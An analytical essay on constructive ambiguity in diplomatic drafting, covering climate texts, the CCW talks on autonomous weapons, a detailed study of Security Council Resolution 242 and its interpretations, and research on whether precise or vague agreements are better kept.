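Susan Biniaz, for decades a lead climate negotiator for the United States, collected drafting techniques from the climate talks in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (2016), starting with punctuation and adding thirty other devices. Some split the difference between opposing views. Others involve "optical fixes", flexibility, or an assurance that the text does not prejudice anyone's position. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* mentions footnotes and the passive voice among Biniaz's examples. The passive is useful because a sentence such as "finance should be provided" does not identify who has to provide it. The article also discusses "consider", a verb that lets states put off a decision while appearing to take one.

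Many of these devices make a text weaker or vaguer without giving it two distinct readings. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, for example, India objected to a "phase-out" of coal power and the parties settled on "phasedown". A country that cuts its coal use by 5 per cent has arguably started to phase it down, and the text does not specify how much it must cut.

The best-known phrase in climate law is "common but differentiated responsibilities", from the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change. Rajamani, in *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*, finds that states share the idea but agree on little about how to differentiate between countries. They did agree that developed countries "should take the lead", but IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*, citing Biniaz, explains that they disagreed about whether the reason was these countries' past emissions, their greater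 means, or both.

The reason industrialized countries should lead determines who has to lead later. If they should lead because they have greater means, a country that grows rich should join them, whatever it emitted in the past. If the reason is past emissions, a newly rich country can point to its short industrial history and wait. The negotiators did not need to settle this in 1992 because they listed the industrialized countries by name in an annex. The list made the vague principle usable, at least until countries' economic circumstances changed. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, states added "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle. Richer countries could read the addition as allowing responsibilities to shift over time, while poorer ones could read it as leaving the old division in place.

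Negotiators can also use a neutral label to avoid naming the thing they disagree about. In negotiating the 1971 agreement on Berlin, the three Western powers held that four-power rights covered the whole city, while the Soviet Union would discuss only the western part, so the text refers to "the relevant area". Lawyers and diplomats have argued for longer over a smaller device, the omission of the word "the" in Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 on the Arab–Israeli conflict.

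Negotiators can also include both sides' preferred principles without ranking them. At Rambouillet in 1999, mediators trying to end the fighting in Kosovo proposed that an international meeting should settle the territory's future after three years. The meeting would base its decision on several considerations, including "the will of the people" and the Helsinki Final Act. Kosovo's Albanians could read the first as supporting independence, since they were the large majority, and Belgrade could read the second as protecting its borders.

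The Albanians signed, but Belgrade did not. Belgrade objected to a NATO-led force as well as to the clause on Kosovo's future, so the episode is not a clean test of the clause's wording. It does show that an ambiguous clause cannot secure a deal when one side objects to the clear parts. Pehar argues in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* that the main actors at Rambouillet implicitly held a "power-centric" view of ambiguity. On such a view, the stronger party can presumably expect its own reading to prevail.

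Parties use **"without prejudice" clauses** to agree openly that they have not settled a question. When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of them already claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty counts as "a renunciation" of an earlier claim or prejudices any party's position on recognizing the claims of others. The article also prohibits new claims, and no activity while the treaty is in force can support or weaken an existing one.

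Article IV is a nearly pure case of deferral. Its wording is quite precise, and nobody has to misread it or be optimistic about it to accept it. The second part matters as much as the first, because without it each claimant would have had a reason to build bases and send settlers while it waited. Few "without prejudice" clauses remove the advantage of acting in the meantime.

Serbia and Kosovo put such a clause in a footnote. Under a 2012 arrangement, Kosovo could take part in regional meetings under its own name followed by an asterisk. The footnote describes the name as "without prejudice to positions on status" and cites both the Security Council resolution on which Serbia relies and the International Court of Justice's opinion on the declaration of independence, on which Kosovo relies.

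**"Shall" and "should".** The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The United States objected because a binding duty might have needed Senate approval. An official read out a change to "should" among the technical corrections, and the conference adopted the text. The change reduced the clause's legal force. The clause remained as precise as before, because it described the same targets, and governments could still present the agreement as a whole as a binding treaty.

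The language versions of an agreement can differ in meaning. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States said in the English text that it "recognizes" the government in Beijing but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Japan Times suggests that the two countries might not have reached agreement without this ambiguity. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which normally means to recognize or admit, in both places. American officials told the Senate that they considered the English wording decisive. People often cite the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué as an example of unequal language versions, but the important difference dates from 1979, because the 1972 Chinese text used a weaker verb, *renshi dao*, which is closer to "be aware of".

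Versions can also differ because one side has deceived the other. The Italian text of the 1889 Treaty of Wuchale required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text made this optional. Ethiopia's emperor rejected the Italian claim, and the two countries went to war. This ambiguity was not constructive, because the emperor had never agreed to leave the question open.

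### What counts as human control of a weapon?

Several of these techniques appear in the current talks on autonomous weapons, which states hold under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A group of government experts prepares the texts. Its draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

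Much of the argument over autonomous weapons has been about how far people must remain in charge. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control", and many governments took up the phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still using it at the latest conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States has preferred the word "judgment", and a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

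Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over ten square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it identifies. The commander has judged that tanks in that area are lawful targets, which may be enough under the American wording. It is less clear whether the commander has control. If control means setting the limits in advance, the commander has it, but if it means being able to watch each attack and call it off, the answer depends on the radio link. "Control" is therefore ambiguous, and adding "meaningful" makes the phrase vague as well.

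The chair of the expert group tried a compromise. A 2025 background paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, is about "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the two camps' nouns, "judgement" and "control", and adds "context-appropriate", which makes it an open standard.

The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contains a set of "elements" for a future instrument. 日本時事新聞's article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarizes them. Under these elements, states should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, suitably limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

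This is more useful than another adjective, since it at least identifies what a commander has to think about. In the drone example, the six hours, the ten square kilometres and the choice of tanks would all need a justification. But "suitably" and "where feasible" still let each army judge its own compliance. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition and had only confirmed general principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was left out of the final text.

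Some states also put their own reading on record. According to another UN transcript, Turkey was ready to join the consensus "on the clear understanding that" the elements had the meaning it described. Such a statement protects a government against the charge that it accepted the other side's reading, but it does not bind anyone else.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it to negotiate a new protocol in 2027, with 25 days of meetings. The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and 10 days of meetings a year. It argued that states could revise a non-binding instrument more easily as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude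 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer that lay between these positions. It provided for a draft protocol by 2028 and 15 days of talks a year.

About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters). Løvold, who openly criticizes the result, gives the most detailed account of the last night, including how the task changed, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

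| Time | Verb | What the group would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | negotiate | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | elaborate | "an instrument" |

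Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, partly confirmed this when he told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", though he did not name them (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Farge reports that diplomats spent hours that night on a handful of words.

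The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞, which worked from the final document, adds that the decision does not prejudge the nature of the instrument. The instrument should specify how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states can implement them. The group must report in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The 2028 deadline matches Schialer's draft and the ten days of meetings a year match the American proposal, so the parties compromised on the timetable and deferred the main question of legal form.

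The change of verb probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The noun matters more, because "instrument" covers anything from a treaty to a set of voluntary guidelines, whereas the cybercrime resolution specified a convention.

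The earlier instructions to the expert group support this. In 2021, according to GGE on LAWS (2022), the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 instruction, reproduced in CCW (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The process has therefore used "elaborate" before, but the subject of the instructions has changed from measures to elements and now to the instrument itself.

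The favourable reading of the outcome is based on that progress. Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which welcomed a mandate to start drafting and called it a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

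Critics focused on what the text no longer contained. Løvold describes an instrument with "no clear content and no settled legal status". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down.

The two readings of the mandate were already diverging on the first day. The reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed from the draft, reportedly because of Russia. A few hours later, Thöni nevertheless told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can regulate. Governments that want prohibitions can argue that the mandate still allows them, while those that don't can point to the deletion.

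This is deferral more than mutual optimism, since all the negotiators knew that the legal form was undecided. It also favours opponents of a protocol, because adopting one in 2028 will require the consent of every party. The supporters' main leverage is outside the CCW, where consensus is not required. On 29 October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The supporters could write their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but the states that make many of these weapons would probably not join.

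## What did the ambiguity in Resolution 242 achieve?

In November 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel's forces to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The resolution did not list the territories or specify whether the withdrawal should cover all of them. Every later negotiation between Israel and its neighbours has started from this text, so its results are unusually well documented.

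### From the June war to the British draft

In six days in June 1967, Israel captured the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, the Golan Heights from Syria, and Gaza and the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt. In *Conceived in Law*, the Canadian law professor Michael Lynk describes mixed signals about what Israel meant to do with this territory. On 19 June its cabinet voted 10 to 9 to offer Egypt and Syria a return to the international borders in exchange for peace, but the offer left out Gaza, Jerusalem and the West Bank. Eight days later the cabinet and parliament voted to annex East Jerusalem and some of the land around it. The Arab states were no more flexible in public, and at a summit in September they resolved on no peace with Israel, no recognition and no negotiations.

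That July, the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on a clear text that would have sent Israel back to its lines of 4 June. Both sides rejected it because they understood what it required. The Arab delegations would have had to acknowledge Israel's right to live in peace, while the text did nothing for the Palestinian refugees. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, had been just as opposed because it gave back everything Israel had won.

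By November the Security Council had several drafts to choose from.

| Draft | Israel withdraws from | Acquiring territory by war |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American states (July) | "all the" occupied territories | Not to be recognized |
| India, Mali and Nigeria (7 November) | "all the territories occupied" | Inadmissible, and so is occupation |
| United States (7 November) | "occupied territories" | Not mentioned |
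| United Kingdom (16 November) | "territories occupied in the recent conflict" | Inadmissible |
| Soviet Union (20 November) | Everything beyond its pre-war positions | Inadmissible |

A resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The United States would probably have blocked any text with "all the", and the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept one that openly let Israel keep land. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, therefore combined the two camps' wording. According to Lynk, he took the withdrawal clause from the American draft, which Eban had vetted to keep out "the" and "all", and the principle against conquest from the other drafts. He pointed to the withdrawal clause when lobbying the Americans and Israelis, and to the principle against conquest when lobbying the Arab, Soviet and non-aligned delegations. Israel's ambassador later recalled that Caradon had tried to insert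 "the" before "territories", and that the Americans and Israelis had refused.

The preamble of the British text emphasizes "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The first paragraph after it declares that a just and lasting peace "should include the application of both the following principles":

- "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict"
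- an end to all claims of belligerency, and respect for every state's right to live in peace "within secure and recognized boundaries"

The French version of the first principle is "retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit". A literal translation back into English would read "from *the* territories occupied".

The Soviet Union tried one last time to get explicit wording with its draft of 20 November. In *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242*, the Israeli lawyer and former ambassador Meir Rosenne reports that this language "was rejected". That is roughly right politically, but the Council never voted on the draft. After the British text passed, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, said he would not insist on a vote.

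### What the delegates said they were voting for

The UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967), the verbatim record of the 22 November meeting, shows that nobody in the room could have missed the ambiguity. Syria's delegate, who opposed the draft, read out a news agency report that Israelis had indicated they "could live" with the British formula. The agency had noted that the draft did not specify a withdrawal to the lines held before 5 June.

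Before the vote, India declared that the draft would commit the Council to Israeli withdrawal from "all the territories", which its delegate listed as Sinai, Gaza, the Old City of Jerusalem, the rest of Jordan's territory west of the Jordan River, and the Syrian territory. India said it would vote on that understanding, but added that "mutual territorial adjustments" were still possible.

Caradon replied without agreeing or disagreeing. He said the draft was a balanced whole, and that adding to it or taking anything away would destroy the balance. He also said that only the resolution itself would bind the members, and that its wording was clear. He then acknowledged that the members no doubt all had their own "views and interpretations and understandings", and all fifteen voted in favour.

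In the explanations that followed, speakers interpreted the resolution differently. Kuznetsov had voted for the text "as interpreted by the representative of India", and took it to mean withdrawal from "all, and we repeat, all" the Arab territories. France relied on the French version, which it considered unambiguous. Eban, who attended without a vote, answered India: "It does not say that which it has specifically and consciously avoided saying." Before the meeting ended, he said he was sending his government only the original English text. Goldberg said that members had voted for the resolution, not for every speech about it, though his own vote also endorsed his own speech.

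India, Nigeria, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Mali explicitly read the resolution as requiring full withdrawal, and France came close. Lynk counts eight members that explicitly read it this way, which is more than the record supports. Ethiopia set out its principles before the vote without interpreting the draft. Brazil opposed any recognition of conquest but accepted that states could redraw their borders by free agreement. Argentina complained that the withdrawal formula was not "fully rounded-off" and would have preferred "all the territories", which suggests it did not think the text already required full withdrawal. The other five, including the United States, gave no reading of the clause.

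However, no member claimed that Israel could keep land without its neighbours' consent. The silence in the record therefore favours Israel less than the silence in the text does.

### The case that the Council did not require full withdrawal

Ruth Lapidoth, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the more careful version of the Israeli argument (Lapidoth, in *Security Council Resolution 242*). She starts from the English wording. The clause refers to "territories", while other drafts had "all the territories", and everyone involved knew the difference. If the drafters had wanted a full withdrawal, they could have used the second phrase.

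The second principle supports this. Israel's pre-war lines with its neighbours were the 1949 armistice lines, which the parties had never accepted as permanent borders. A week before the vote, Goldberg told the Council that neither these lines nor the 1967 ceasefire lines were secure or recognized. Lapidoth argues that calling for "secure and recognized boundaries" would have been pointless if Israel had to return to the 1949 lines anyway.

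The preamble is the obvious difficulty, and Lapidoth answers it by distinguishing acquisition from occupation. Acquiring territory means gaining sovereignty over it, whereas an occupying army only controls it and may lawfully stay until there is a peace treaty if it fought in self-defence. The draft by India, Mali and Nigeria had condemned "occupation or acquisition", but the final text condemns only acquisition. Rosenne goes further, arguing that preambles create no legal obligations and that the rule against conquest applies to aggressors, not to states that take land while defending themselves.

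Lapidoth suggests that *des* in the French text is ambiguous, since it can be a plural indefinite article as well as a contraction of *de* and *les* ("from the"). This reading is doubtful because *retrait* takes *de*, and an indefinite phrase after it would normally be *de territoires*. Rosenne concedes as much and calls the French version a mistranslation. Both have a better argument in the history of the text. Caradon wrote it in English, the Council negotiated it mostly in English, and ten of its members spoke in English and three in French. They think the original should prevail if one version is open and the other is not.

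Rosenne treats the resolution as the basis of a legal right to "defensible borders", while Lapidoth finds only a duty to negotiate in good faith, with nothing in the text about how far Israel should withdraw or where. She also rejects the claim that Israel met its obligation by returning Sinai, which was most of the land by area. Her conclusion fits the evidence better. Eban himself told the Council that the drafters had left out the crucial words to avoid prejudicing any party's negotiating position, so the omission cannot have decided the point in Israel's favour.

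### The case that it did

Lynk starts from the preamble. By 1967 it was settled law that a state could not gain title to land by force, and the Council repeated this rule in the preamble. If Israel could choose which conquered territories to keep, the withdrawal clause would permit what the preamble rules out. Lawyers normally prefer a reading that keeps a text consistent with itself and with general law. In 1970 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a declaration that no territory gained by the threat or use of force "shall be recognized as legal". Lynk adds that the rule against conquest makes no exception for wars of self-defence.

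Lynk borrows an argument from the British lawyer John McHugo that the missing "the" in the withdrawal clause does not mean "some". The resolution also affirms the need to guarantee freedom of navigation "through international waterways in the area". That phrase has no "the" or "all" either, yet nobody supposes that the Council meant to open the Suez Canal and leave the Straits of Tiran closed.

This shows that the English text can mean full withdrawal, but not that it must, because the two phrases have different drafting histories despite sharing the same grammar. Nobody had proposed "all waterways" and been refused.

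The French text matters more to the argument for full withdrawal. English and French had equal status in the Council, so a reader should look for a meaning that fits both. "From territories" can include all the territories, while *des territoires* is hard to read as only some of them, so the shared meaning is full withdrawal. This is similar to the method in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires readers to try to reconcile authentic texts before choosing between them.

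The two sides are closer than their dispute over the definite article suggests. Lapidoth does not claim that Israel may annex land unilaterally, and India, Brazil and Caradon all accepted that the parties could adjust the old lines by agreement. Caradon later mentioned Latrun, an awkward bulge in the armistice line west of Jerusalem. The two sides disagree about what happens if the parties cannot agree. Suppose Israel had asked Jordan for Latrun in exchange for land elsewhere and Jordan had refused. On Lynk's reading, Jordan would have been entitled to get Latrun back, so Israel would have had to make an offer Jordan would accept. On the other reading, there would have been no agreed boundary yet and the Israeli army could have stayed until there was one, so Jordan would have been under more pressure to settle.

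### How to read a Security Council resolution

Both camps borrow the rules for interpreting treaties, but a resolution isn't a treaty. The International Court of Justice addressed the difference in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. It had to decide whether Resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration in 1999, prohibited such a declaration.

The Court held that the Vienna Convention's rules may provide guidance but that other factors also matter. A single body adopts a resolution by vote, and the resolution can bind states that had no part in writing it. The reader may therefore need to examine what Council members said when they adopted the text, the Council's other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and the states affected. The Court also compared Resolution 1244 with a resolution on Cyprus from the same month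 that spelled out what a final settlement must contain. The Council had set no such terms for Kosovo, and the Court concluded that Resolution 1244 did not prohibit the declaration.

For Resolution 242, these factors do not all favour the same side. The Cyprus comparison helps Lapidoth, since it treats the Council's failure to use words it plainly had available as meaningful. The members' statements help Lynk, though less than he claims. It is also unclear how much weight to give to speeches when the sponsor has just told everyone that only the text will bind them. (The same difficulty came up over Resolution 1441 on Iraq in 2002.)

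Rosenne quotes Kuznetsov as saying that the wording left "much leeway for different interpretations", under which Israel could withdraw only as far as it found convenient. Rosenne dates the remark to after the resolution was adopted, which is hard to reconcile with what Kuznetsov told the Council minutes after the vote. The remark appears to come from the debate on the American draft about two weeks earlier. It still gives Rosenne some support, because Caradon took his withdrawal clause from that draft. It suggests that Moscow knew the clause could allow a partial withdrawal, failed to get it changed, and then denied that it could be read that way.

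The later resolutions are the clearest evidence, and they support Lynk on the most important point. The Council has repeated the principle against conquest several times. In Resolution 2334 of 2016, it said it would recognize no changes to the lines of 4 June 1967 "other than those agreed by the parties through negotiations". This allows swaps but makes the old line the default. A resolution of 2016 is arguably poor evidence of what fifteen governments meant in 1967, but if they meant different things, they had no common intention to discover, and the Council's later position is a reasonable way to fill the gap.

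### What the parties did with it

In the short run, the ambiguity produced a unanimous vote after five months of failure, while the ceasefire was breaking down. In October Egypt had sunk an Israeli destroyer and Israel had shelled the area around the Suez Canal. The vote also gave the UN a mediator, the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring.

The text also lasted. It was only a recommendation, since the Council had not used its power to make binding decisions, but the parties accepted it one by one. Syria did so after the war of October 1973, when the Council called for negotiations to carry out Resolution 242 "in all of its parts". According to Lapidoth, Israel's peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994 refer to it, as do the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians in 1993 and 1995. A text that either side had rejected in 1967 probably could not have played this role.

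Omar Dajani, a law professor who has advised both the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the UN, thinks the ambiguity's harms outweighed its benefits. *Forty Years Without Resolve* (Dajani 2007) compares the points that the Council made clear with those that it did not. The two clear points were that ships of all nations were to have free passage through the region's waterways and that every state there had a right to exist in peace. Egypt and Israel had fought over free passage, yet they wrote it into their peace agreement without controversy. The right to exist took any settlement that did not recognize Israel off the agenda, although the Arab states had ruled out recognition less than three months before the vote.

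The Council left four other points open: how far Israel should withdraw, whether peace meant full relations or only an end to fighting, who should move first, and what a "just settlement" for the refugees would be. It did not mention the Palestinians by name or their right to self-determination. These questions dominated the talks for decades.

The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the Council was vague only where it could not agree. These harder problems would have taken longer to solve under any wording. Recognition of Israel is the best evidence for Dajani's view, since it was a hard problem and the clear wording seemed to help.

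Dajani describes three ways in which the ambiguity did harm. Because the text meant different things to different parties, a government that accepted it revealed little about the terms it would accept in a settlement. When Jarring sent the parties questions, they repeated their old positions. In February 1971 he tried to make the terms precise himself, proposing that Israel leave all Egyptian territory and that Egypt commit itself to a peace agreement. Egypt agreed, but Israel was furious that he had stopped acting as a messenger, and his mission ended soon afterwards, before the next war in 1973.

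The text also did little to exclude extreme demands, so the parties began with them. Six weeks after the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, visited Jerusalem in 1977, Israel began to build four new settlements in Sinai. At the thirteen-day Camp David summit in 1978, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, insisted until the tenth day on keeping the Sinai settlements. Sadat refused full diplomatic relations until the eighth day.

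Finally, the ambiguity let both sides declare victory in 1967 but made it harder for either to admit a concession later, because leaders who wanted to compromise could not say that the Council required it. In talks with Syria in the winter of 1999–2000, the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak drew back from a full withdrawal from the Golan Heights and cited a poll in which 13 per cent of Israelis supported one. Successive governments had told the public that Resolution 242 allowed Israel to keep territory, so Barak could not claim that it required a full withdrawal.

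Some of this would have happened even with a precise text. Governments would still have opened with high demands, and Barak's problem was mainly that the Golan was popular. Lynk, who does not favour the Israeli reading, calls it "intriguing but shallow" to blame constructive ambiguity for the resolution's failure. He points out that the Council adopted several clear resolutions in the 1970s and 1980s, including on Jerusalem and the settlements, and Israel evaded or defied those too. Dajani admits that nobody can know how the parties would have reacted to a clearer text. But his argument does not depend on the Council being able to enforce one, because a clear recommendation can still narrow the bargaining and give a leader an excuse.

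The peace with Egypt shows that ambiguity need not prevent a settlement. Israel returned the whole of Sinai because Egypt offered full peace and because President Carter's administration told both sides that it read the resolution as requiring full withdrawal in exchange for full relations and firm security arrangements. Later American administrations declined to say how they read it and left the ambiguity to the parties, who did not resolve it for the Golan or the West Bank.

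Even at Camp David, the negotiators deferred what they could not settle. Egypt wanted the phrase about acquiring territory by war in the section on the West Bank and Gaza. Israel refused, so the negotiators attached the full text of Resolution 242 as an annex. Lapidoth reads the annex as Egypt's implied acceptance of the English version. Dajani's account suggests it was closer to a second agreement to disagree. Israel's treaty with Jordan also deferred part of the problem. According to the International Court of Justice, the treaty fixed the border along the line from the time of British rule but treated the stretch beside the West Bank as merely "administrative".

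The ambiguity probably did the most harm because Resolution 242, unlike the Antarctic Treaty, did not stop anyone from strengthening a claim while the question stayed open. On the day of the vote, Syria's delegate read out a newspaper report about a new Israeli settlement in Sinai, one of four in the occupied territories since June. By 2023, according to the International Court of Justice, about 465,000 settlers lived in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem. Each of them makes a full withdrawal harder to carry out, whether or not the resolution requires one.

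### The Court's 2024 opinion

In July 2024 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza. By 11 votes to 4, it found Israel's continued presence there unlawful and held that it must end as rapidly as possible (Becker, *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices*). The opinion did not settle the argument over Resolution 242, because the Court hardly discussed the text. It mentioned the resolution in three paragraphs. In one it quoted the withdrawal clause in English without comment, in another it noted that the Council had called on the parties in 1973 to carry the resolution out, and in the third it cited the resolution as a place where the Council had emphasized the rule against taking territory by force.

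The International Court of Justice relied mainly on that rule to decide the question of territory. It found that Israel's settlements, infrastructure and extension of its own law amounted to unlawful annexation of large parts of the occupied land. It added that occupation alone cannot give a state title to territory, "regardless of the circumstances" in which the occupation began. This contradicts most of Rosenne's argument about self-defence. For the Palestinian territories, the Court's opinion also contradicts Lapidoth's view that Israel may lawfully remain until there is a peace treaty. It does not affect her narrower claim that Resolution 242 does not itself require a full withdrawal, but that claim matters much less if general law requires one anyway.

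Sjahputra (2025), in *O Simultaneity, Thou Shan’t Flee to Unholy Divinity!*, sees a more direct rejection of the Israeli reading. He contrasts the separate opinions of two judges. In the Court's 2004 case on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, Rosalyn Higgins relied on Resolution 242 and a later resolution to argue that the two sides had to "move forward simultaneously", through negotiation. In 2024 Dire Tladi applied the treaty rules to the word "both" in "both the following principles" and denied that it made one side's duty wait for the other's. The majority's conclusions fit Tladi's reading better. But Sjahputra concedes that the majority offered almost no interpretation of the resolution in either case, so the Court probably avoided the ambiguity rather than resolving it.

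Some participants urged the Court not to answer, arguing that an opinion might disrupt the framework for negotiations. The Court replied that any such effect was "a matter of conjecture". The opinion is not binding and does not cover the Golan Heights.

### Statehood in Resolution 2803

The Council again used careful wording on 17 November 2025, when it voted 13 to none, with two abstentions, to endorse President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza. *Resolution 2803* (2025) refers only to "prior relevant" resolutions and does not name Resolution 242, but it mentions Palestinian statehood, which Resolution 242 did not. Under the 2025 text, conditions "may finally be in place for a credible pathway" to self-determination and a state once the Palestinian Authority has faithfully carried out its reforms and the rebuilding of Gaza has advanced.

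This technique differs from the one used in 1967. The withdrawal clause in Resolution 242 has two readings, one of which places a large obligation on Israel, whereas the statehood sentence really has only one reading and obliges nobody to do anything. It says only that conditions "may" be in place for a pathway, and the pathway need only be credible. The resolution containing that sentence also leaves the reforms to "various proposals", including an American plan of 2020 and a Saudi-French one, and does not specify who will judge whether the Authority has completed them.

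The plan, which the Council attached as an annex, has a version of the sentence that is slightly more favorable to Palestinian statehood. In that version, the pathway may open "while" Gaza's redevelopment advances, and statehood is recognized as "the aspiration of the Palestinian people". The Council's own paragraph uses "after" instead of "while" and omits the aspiration. In the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2025), the United States calls this "carefully negotiated language" that charts "a possible pathway". According to the United Nations, Pakistan complained that it had asked for a clear political path to statehood and that the text did not contain one.

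## Do precise agreements work better than vague ones?

Resolution 242 does not show whether a clearer text would have worked better, because the Security Council was vague only where its members disagreed. Researchers who compare hundreds of agreements have the same problem. They can count how often states keep precise and vague promises, but the states chose the wording for reasons that may also affect whether they comply.

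### Why a simple comparison misleads

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned the finding that states comply with most of their treaties. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram 2016) cites them for the argument that states promise only what they already planned to do. Precise wording doesn't prevent this. A whaling nation in the 1960s, for example, could comply with its quotas without changing its behavior. *Discretion in International Environmental Law* (Grandits 2023) mentions that the quotas were so high that they allowed fleets to kill tens of thousands of whales.

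Suppose that states make 100 commitments, half of them easy and half hard, and that they keep 90 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, whatever the wording. If negotiators write 40 of the easy commitments and 10 of the hard ones precisely and leave the other 50 vague, states will keep 80 per cent of the precise commitments and 50 per cent of the vague ones. Precision has no effect on compliance in this example, and the 30-point gap arises only because more of the easy commitments were written precisely.

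The bias can also make precise agreements look less effective than they are. States tend to insist on precise terms when they expect the other side to cheat, as in arms control, and they may break those commitments more often because cheating was more likely from the start.

Compliance is also hard to measure. Breaches of a vague commitment are harder to prove, so vague commitments will show fewer proven breaches even if states take them less seriously. Partly for this reason, Grandits sets compliance rates aside and asks whether a provision changes what states do.

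Comparing states that ratified a treaty with states that did not doesn't fully solve the problem either. Simmons, a political scientist who studies treaty compliance, points out that the comparison may understate a treaty's effect, since states that haven't joined sometimes adopt its norms too.

### What states choose to write precisely

In the working paper *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong examine how states choose their wording, using a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Two trained coders rated the precision of each agreement on a four-point scale, based mainly on how easy it would be to tell whether a state was complying. A third coder then reviewed all the ratings and changed 15 per cent of them.

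Most of the agreements were fairly precise, with 83 per cent in the top two categories. The share in the bottom two was 2 per cent for economic agreements, 19 per cent for security, 30 per cent for the environment and 39 per cent for human rights.

Koremenos and Hong explain these differences by the kind of problem the states were trying to solve. Rivals that agree to cut their missiles want an exact figure, because the one that cuts more may end up worse off than with no agreement. States that agree to abolish child labour are each better off than before, even if some define a child as anyone under 15 and others as anyone under 18, so they can sign a vague text without agreeing on the age.

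In Koremenos and Hong's sample, agreements that required states to coordinate on one exact outcome had about six times the odds of a higher precision rating as those in which states only disagreed about the best terms. Once they controlled for differences in the underlying problem and for the number of parties, human rights agreements were no longer significantly vaguer than security agreements. The coders had to infer the underlying problem from each agreement and its history, which leaves room for error, though different people rated the problem and the precision. The result illustrates the selection problem, because precise and vague agreements differ before any state has complied with or broken them.

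Koremenos and Hong report an earlier finding by Koremenos that vaguer agreements are significantly more likely to give an international body authority over disputes. Bodansky expected the opposite, that states would insist on rules wherever a third party might interpret the text. The finding suggests that it is less anomalous than he thought for trade and human rights law to rely on standards. States may accept vague terms more readily when somebody can later clarify them, or they may set up a tribunal because they know the terms are vague.

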